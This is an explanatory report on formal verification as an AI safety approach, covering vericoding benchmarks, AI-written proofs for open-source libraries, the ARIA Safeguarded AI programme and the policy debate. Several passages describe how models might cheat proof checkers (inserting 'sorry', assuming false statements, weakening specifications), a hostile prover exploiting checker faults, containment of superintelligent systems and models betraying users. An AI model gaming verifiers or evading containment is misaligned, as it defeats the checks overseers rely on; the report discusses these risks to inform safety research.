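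The checker still has to be correct, and the model must not be able to bypass it. Lean has a command, "sorry", that leaves a gap in a proof to be filled later, and Dafny lets a programmer assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both and stopped models from replacing the specification with one that is always true. They also prepared for a model that would open a comment in one part of the file and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this. Faults in the checker are harder to guard against, which is why the Fermat project used two outside checkers.

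A valid proof can also be worthless if its assumptions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI translator that received a deliberately wrong calculation: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The translator declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. This made the false claim provable, because any statement about numbers that don't exist counts as true.

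Engineers do not have to trust the compiler if they prove the property of the compiled program, as Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team did this for a complete Linux program for x86, the family of processors in most personal computers and servers. The method works for any programming language, but it requires a mathematical model of the processor's instructions, and real chips may not match the model. The Ethereum Foundation examined one set of Lean proofs about a virtual machine and found that they depended on the correctness of Lean's core checker, the software that extracted the design into Lean, and a hand-made translation of the processor's official specification.

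### The vericoding benchmark

Tegmark helped build the benchmark and presented its main results in his November 2025 talk. The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications. The AI system has to write both the program and the proof, usually within five attempts. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine general-purpose language models, with no special training, on the tasks that passed their quality checks.

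| Language | Tasks tested | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,300 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | about 2,200 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | about 2,400 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The talk gave only the combined figures. They fairly measure what someone could achieve by running all nine models, since the checker would identify the valid answers, but they overstate what any one model could do.

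Tegmark also reported that success on an easier task, supplying the hints Dafny needs to verify an existing program, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% came from a single model, Claude 3 Opus, while the 96% again combines several models. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, so the single-model failure rate still fell rapidly, from 32% to 11%.

The Lean score is low partly because of how the experiment was set up. A person writing a Lean proof sees what remains to be proved after every step, but the models were shown this only about five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. In Rust, the models had to handle machine-level problems such as numbers that grow too large for their storage, which Dafny avoids by using mathematical numbers with no size limit.

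The tasks are small, usually needing fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that an AI system had translated badly from another language. Roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs were therefore valid but proved something other than what the original task intended.

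A newer benchmark uses hand-checked specifications from a cryptography library in real use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a model working on this library must use the project's existing definitions and repair unfinished proofs without changing the trusted specification. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, reports that some of the benchmark's proofs take a human expert days, and that GPT-5-mini completed 17 of 65 in preliminary tests. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

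Larger projects provide better evidence about 2026. In February the verification company Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from one proof assistant, Rocq, into another, Lean, and verified the result. The project took about two person-days. The company estimated that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, or about 350 times as much labor, but this estimate is the company's own, and textbook material is tidier than most software.

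### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Theorem and Anthropic published a much larger project on software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software by fuzzing.

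A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library and reports any crash. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into statements to prove. Each requires the program to finish normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share.

This was a clever way to get specifications with little work, because engineers had already decided what to test and "does not crash" means much the same thing for every library. Ammann had already suggested that AI could derive specifications from old code and its tests. But not crashing is a weak property, because a library that returns the wrong answer every time could still satisfy it. Claude proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for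 its data format.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply only to the patched code.

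EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves and a fixed amount of memory. Each program must run a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, and contain all the code it needs. Most computers use other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so the proofs do not automatically apply to them. Anthropic also released specifications for tests that Claude could not prove, so the 239 successes are not a success rate.

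The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's post names 15 authors, and if all of them had worked full time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year. This estimate excludes computing costs and any tools the researchers had built beforehand. The seL4 team put far more work into a single kernel, but they proved that it does everything its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash.

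AI has made each line of proof cheaper to write, but it has not made proofs shorter. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of its proofs in the title, and OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines for each line of C, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, at eight times the length of the compiler.

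Cheaper proofs matter most when software changes, because the old proofs then need repair. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account by the verification company Galois, found that Claude could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. A June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026) describes a project to verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts. Claude handled proof repairs and routine cases in 39,000 lines of Lean, but people still had to supply the new proof strategies. The same presentation quotes an engineer on Microsoft's cryptography library as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

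### Has modelling become cheaper too?

Dickson's doubts about modelling have held up less well for software than for the physical world. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to translate the internals of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each translated function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and filed 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

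Security auditors have also begun to use AI agents for formal verification. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes six months in which agents built analysis tools and a Lean model for a new virtual machine that had almost no developer tools. The work produced 95 checked proofs, and the tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

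Without careful testing, AI-written models are much less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading language models wrote formal models of real distributed systems. Nearly all the formal models were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. One of the systems was Etcd, an open-source data store that uses Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. When the researchers asked Claude to model Etcd's implementation of Raft, it essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper. In another case, the AI's model kept old votes that the real program overwrites. A valid proof about either model could still be wrong about the software.

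Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their conclusion fits the results from benchmarks and from translating ordinary-language requirements. An accurate model can also be awkward to use in proofs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a proof assistant may make it easy to prove things about a program that works through a list from one end, but hard if the program starts from the other end, even if both versions give the same answers.

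Dickson was right about where the difficulty would lie, but he underestimated how much AI could help when the thing being modelled is a program. The agents working on CPython could run the real program as often as needed and compare the results within seconds. Nobody can do this with a human cell or a national power grid. An AI system might write the equations for those just as quickly, but people would still need measurements to justify them.

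The results are even less informative about general-purpose agents. Suppose an AI assistant runs entirely on verified libraries and emails a customer's medical records to a stranger. No library crashes, and every proof remains valid. Even with faster proofs, ruling out the email would require somebody to write a specification that separates permitted disclosures from forbidden ones, and a world model that covers who the recipients are.

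### Would capable provers arrive too late?

Dickson also argued that if formal verification depends on help from a superintelligent AI system, the help will come too late, because that system is the danger people wanted to guard against.

Ammann replied that the necessary skills resemble those that AI systems already have, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems. She also intends guaranteed safe AI only for systems that are capable enough to help someone cause large-scale harm but unable to discover and exploit new physics by simulation alone. She has largely been right about software, since AI systems well short of superintelligence now write proofs that were impractical in 2024.

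But AI did not start helping with proofs before it became a threat to software. Anthropic begins its post on the 123 libraries by saying that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. A model that can work out why a program is safe can often find its flaws too, and the project turned up hundreds of new bugs along with its proofs. An attacker needs only one of those bugs, while defenders have to verify or repair the code and then persuade everyone to install the new version.

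Another reply is that a prover can be confined to mathematics. Its operators could run it offline, give it a formal statement without explaining why the statement matters, and send its proof straight to a checker. People would learn only whether the checker had accepted the proof. A hostile prover could withhold proofs or try to exploit a fault in the checker, but using several independent checkers would make such an exploit much harder.

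This works well when people have already written the program and the specification. It works less well for vericoding, because the AI-written program will run in the real world. If the specification only requires the program to add two numbers correctly, the program might still leak the numbers through the time it takes to answer. A code review might miss the leak, and the proof would not rule it out.

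An AI system is hardest to confine when it helps with modelling. A system that helps to write a world model for a power grid has to know about power grids, and engineers have to read its suggestions. The narrow AI systems that Ammann recommends for this job might reduce the risk, but the large projects of 2026 used Claude, a general-purpose model, so they provide no evidence that a narrow system could do the modelling. Modelling is also the part of the work where the timing objection is strongest.

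## Should verification take priority over other safety work?

Few people on either side of this dispute want the other side to stop work. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and values a portfolio of approaches in such a new field. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach may fail and would not remove every risk from AI, but deserves serious investment. The two sides disagree about how much money and talent verification should get and how much its supporters can honestly promise.

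### Would anyone choose the verified system?

Suppose two companies sell AI systems that run warehouses. One lets its system do whatever works. The other lets its system act only when a verifier can prove the action safe, so it must pay for a world model and turn down jobs that the model doesn't cover. Most customers will probably choose the first company unless accidents, insurers or regulators make that company's product more expensive.

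Hatfield-Dodds questions plans to replace general AI with verified software because he doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best. Where they fall short, people will use machine learning anyway, and somebody will still have to deal with its risks.

Dalrymple expected such objections when he wrote his 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI, the British government programme. He gave each of its three technical areas a claim to refute: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI systems trained to meet such a specification would not be competitive, and that customers would choose mainstream AI even if those systems were competitive.

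His plan, however, required the leading AI powers to agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI, so verified systems would not have to win an open race. He modelled their choice as a game whose outcome depends on how many years the cautious path would take and what share of unconstrained AI's profits it would earn in the meantime. If the path is long and earns little, the players prefer racing to mutual restraint. If it is somewhat shorter or more profitable, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint but each player gains by cheating. If it is shorter or more profitable still, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is each player's best choice as long as the others hold back too.

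Dalrymple thought people currently expected the cautious path to take 30 years and earn 3%, which would make cooperation undesirable. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, enough to create a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. These numbers are assumptions, and cooperation still fails if the players distrust one another, because a company that settled for 6% while its rivals raced would fall far behind.

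In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview, he guessed that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer fits. Such tasks leave an AI system no room for hidden messages. This estimate does not confirm the 6% figure, because it measures a share of the economy rather than of AI's potential profits.

The market objection is weaker where customers already refuse to use unreliable AI. Dalrymple looked for applications of this kind, such as balancing power grids and planning clinical trials. A verified grid controller would mainly have to beat the methods grid operators use today.

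### When a tool becomes an agent

Some people hope to avoid the danger by building AI systems that only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in a widely read critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool only shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected this distinction. If people could get most of the benefits from tools and check each suggestion before acting on it, they would have less need for a proof that an agent was friendly.

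In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps is an unusually easy case because everyone knows what makes a route good. A tool that planned an economic policy would have to search an enormous number of plans for one that people would want, and its users might be unable to foresee what the plan would do. Its designers would need much of the same theory as the designers of an agent. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen added the economic argument that users have good reasons to turn their tools into agents, because agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can learn faster by choosing which information to collect.

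Hatfield-Dodds points out that a few lines of code are enough to make the tool control a robot. The code runs a loop that asks the tool what the robot should do next, has it write the answer as commands, sends them to the robot and reports what happened before asking again. Many of today's AI agents work in roughly this way, with a language model that receives the result of each action and chooses the next.

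This is a strong objection to relying on a general question-answering system to remain a tool. It matters less for narrow software, since a loop around a verified sorting program only produces more sorted lists. It also matters less when a gatekeeper controls the robot, because every command in the loop still has to pass the check. But a proof about one installation doesn't prevent somebody from running another copy of the model without a gatekeeper.

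### What narrow guarantees could protect

Ammann argues that a narrow guarantee can limit the damage a general system does. This is Ammann's best answer to the complaint that supporters argue from narrow systems to general dangers. If nobody can hack a power grid's control software, neither a criminal nor a rogue AI can cause a blackout that way, and the grid's engineers do not have to prove anything about the attacker. Ammann expects this to be one of the approach's main benefits, and suggests verifying water supplies, transport systems and computer hardware as well. The same method could produce many such narrow guarantees.

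Such protection has a precedent in software. From 2012 to 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran the HACMS programme, which built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter. Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert teams of attackers could not break the software. She contrasts proof with finding and fixing bugs one at a time, since a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

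Dalrymple applies the same idea to physical machines. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he imagines an automated factory that makes protective masks for a pandemic. The verifier only has to show that the robots make masks and cannot make drones, not that a particular genetic sequence is harmless. This is a much easier specification than "never harm a person", but it does not stop the owner of a laboratory elsewhere from making a virus. Even a verified power grid would be vulnerable to someone who tricked an operator into revealing a valid password.

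Critics could also point out that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated the complete design with a powerful general-purpose AI system behind the gatekeeper. Ammann cited aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles as areas where the methods were already useful or soon would be. Those examples do not show that a gatekeeper can contain a much more capable system while still letting it do valuable work.

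Supporters also expect costs to fall as developers reuse their models and specifications. Suppose a model and specification of a power grid cost £10 million, and thorough testing of each new AI controller costs £2 million. If the gatekeeper reduces the cost of checking a controller to £500,000, it saves £1.5 million each time and pays for itself with the seventh controller. An operator who replaced the controller once a year would take seven years to recover the initial cost, and would have to keep updating the model as the grid changed. The initial cost would be recovered sooner if several companies wanted to offer controllers for the same grid.

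Proofs could also help parties who distrust each other. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Ammann suggests that a data centre could show it had stayed within the limit by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The other country would not have to see the model or its training data. An assurance based on tests of the model would be harder to check without access to commercial or military secrets. But the proof would rely on a record of what the computers did, so both countries would still have to trust the hardware that made the record.

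### The case for funding neglected work

Since nobody knows when AI will become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, Ammann wants researchers to prepare an "anytime" portfolio of methods that would be ready at different dates. People could then use the best combination available whenever the need arose. Dalrymple argued in 2024 that quantitative guarantees received very little research effort, even by the standards of AI safety, because most people considered them either impossible or too slow to be worth pursuing. Dewey had supported modest funding for agent theory partly because it was neglected.

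Work that is unlikely to prove crucial can still be worth funding when few people are doing it. Suppose a funder thinks verification has only a 5% chance of being crucial, but that one more team would raise the chance of having it ready in time from 10% to 20%. That team would add 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point, to the overall chance of success. Better testing might have a 90% chance of being crucial, but a new team would join hundreds of others and might raise testing's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. It would add about 0.27 points overall, roughly half as much.

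The advantage disappears as the neglected field grows. If several verification teams already exist and the next would improve the odds by only 3 points, it would add 0.15 points, and the funder should choose testing. The argument therefore supports some investment in verification but does not justify prioritizing it over everything else. Neglect can also be a bad sign, because other researchers may have correctly decided that an idea would not work.

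Parts of the field are also no longer neglected. AI companies, for their own reasons, now train models to write proofs, and vericoding results have improved quickly. Far fewer people are trying to build sound world models of physical systems or work out what such systems should guarantee. A funder who accepts the portfolio argument should probably concentrate on these two problems.

### The British experiment

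The largest public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple wanted to show that an AI system with quantitative safety guarantees could perform better and more robustly than existing operations in at least one narrow field where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds. He also wanted at least one organisation to use such a system in its real operations.

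ARIA's programme for guaranteed safe AI funded 22 theory projects, on topics from probability to the mathematics of how models combine. One was Kosoy's work on the learning theory of safe agents, so the programme also supported research on agent theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed her project as closed by September 2026. Nine teams began exploring practical applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

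In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme shortly before applications were due to close. It had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon appear without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

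ARIA next dropped its plan for a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. In its update on the programme after Dalrymple's pivot, ARIA said it was moving to cybersecurity because the need there was more urgent and because fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. The existing projects could run to their scheduled end.

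Dalrymple was still programme director in November 2025. Ammann later took over from him, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026 she published a new thesis to replace his. She wrote that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

| Area in the 2024 plan | Original aim | Position in late 2026 |
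|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, now called tooling | A language for world models and specifications, with a proof checker | Has a wider scope and the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | AI systems that help write models, search for proofs and run as verified controllers | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | A working gatekeeper in an area such as power, telecommunications or supply chains | Concentrates on cybersecurity, with eight new projects worth £22 million |

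The cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In her letter about the funding call, Ammann describes a plan for teams to work in eight-week sprints. After each sprint, an independent group would attack what the teams had built. This should produce evidence much faster than the original plan, because researchers can attack software immediately, while a power company may take years to trust a new controller.

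By late 2026 the programme had produced more theory and preparation than working systems. One applications team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. In the July interview, Dalrymple said that a document hundreds of pages long on the theory of world-modelling was due in September. Programmers had begun work on Kolm, a database in which many AI systems could build a large proof together. He still expected useful tools by the end of 2027, but there was nothing yet for people to try. ARIA's page in early December described no gatekeeper in use at any company.

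The missing demonstration is weak evidence against gatekeepers, because ARIA cancelled the work before anyone could find out whether it would succeed. The cancellation is better evidence about priorities, because ARIA had set aside money for this design and had a director who believed in it, yet decided the money would do more good elsewhere. Ammann still lists power grids, supply chains and medical devices as later uses, and ARIA may issue another call for applications in 2027.

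Ammann also concedes in her thesis that verification depends on other safety work. AI agents are supposed to do most of the modelling and proving without being trusted blindly, but how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

By mid-2026 Dalrymple had stopped presenting verification as the main way to prevent a catastrophe. He still thought it was technically possible. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said that people could build containers that a superintelligent system would be unable to escape for another 20 or 30 years, and could safely get narrow, unique answers from it. But he no longer believed in the international agreement needed to make everybody work this way.

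Dalrymple gave two main reasons for this. First, Reuters had reported in late 2025 that China was running a huge project to make its own advanced chip-making machines, which it could not buy from the Dutch company ASML. Dalrymple thought that even a credible chance of success would make China unwilling to accept a joint slowdown. Second, he thought governments and companies had become less worried about AI, so they saw less reason to cooperate. He still thought the US and China could agree to restrict public access to the most dangerous models, since both countries could continue to race.

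He also doubted that the method would be ready in time. In 2022 he had predicted that his original design would take five to ten years, which some people considered wildly optimistic. By 2026 he thought that was probably too slow, because the method would already need to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

At the same time, he had become much more hopeful about ordinary training. He had questioned each new generation of language models to see whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 some began to give answers that impressed him. He also cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated ways. If training one bad trait can bring out others, he reasons, the same may be true of good traits, and companies have a reason to encourage those because misaligned products sell badly. He puts the chance of an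 AI catastrophe below 5%. According to the episode's introduction, which an AI model wrote, his estimate in 2022 was between 70% and 80%.

Other people have little reason to adopt Dalrymple's number, since he calls his evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". A model that had only learned to sound wise would give the same answers as a wise one. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described a future in which models do months of work at a time but have perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of seriously betraying their user along the way.

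Dalrymple proposes having many AI systems check one another. If 20 systems each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of turning against their users on a given day, the chance that a majority do so on the same day is less than one in 10^27. But copies of one model may share a fault that the same situation triggers in all of them. If all 20 always failed together, the daily risk would still be one in 1,000, which adds up to about 31% over a year. Dalrymple thinks that giving each system different standing instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and that using different models would be better still. His case depends heavily on how closely the systems' failures are related, which needs to be tested by experiment.

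Dalrymple still sees a use for formal proofs. He expects rogue AI systems to exist and wants well-behaved systems to form a coalition against them. Coalition members would use tools such as Kolm to prove to each other that their software and plans are sound. The 2024 plan used verification to get safe work out of AI systems that nobody trusted. In his new plan, he assumes that many AI systems will be trustworthy and proposes that they use proofs to cooperate.

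### LawZero and the Singapore Consensus

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in 2025 to develop his cautious predictor, Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical framework for the predictor's safety in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, far more than ARIA's whole budget for Safeguarded AI. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to use Canadian computing power.

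The two governments have bet heavily on designing safety in from the start, but only partly on formal verification. LawZero's central guarantee is about what training is likely to produce, rather than a proof that each action is safe in a world model that people have audited. The predictor is also a kind of tool, so Hatfield-Dodds's loop could turn it into an agent. Bengio's plan to use it as a guardrail on other agents uses that fact, but doesn't prevent someone with a copy from using it differently.

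The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which draws on a wider group of experts, does not put verification first. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, and its contributors included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. It divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment, and it treats these three areas as layers of defence that work together. Formal verification appears in the first area, alongside work on specifying goals and training systems to follow them. The document recommends research but places no duties on developers, so it falls well short of the agreement on gatekeepers that Dalrymple once hoped for.

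### What developers and the law rely on now

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly rely on training models to behave well, testing them before release, having experts try to provoke bad behaviour and watching for problems during use. These methods are much easier to apply to a general assistant than a proof would be.

In an outside review in October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

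A safety case that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR's review therefore supports the view that developers need better evidence, but it does not show that verification can supply it. The question was whether a general-purpose model has harmful aims that it might act on, and nobody knows how to state that as a property a verifier could check. More research on monitoring, or on reading a model's internal workings, might reduce the uncertainty sooner. Verification could still help by making the computers and infrastructure around such a model harder for it to attack if it misbehaved.

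American law does not require developers to use verification either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

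None of the three laws requires a mathematical proof of safety. A developer could include one in its published framework, and an Illinois auditor could examine it, but a developer can also comply with only tests and monitoring. The laws therefore do little to close the price gap between the two warehouse companies, because the one that verifies its system still pays for work its competitor can skip.
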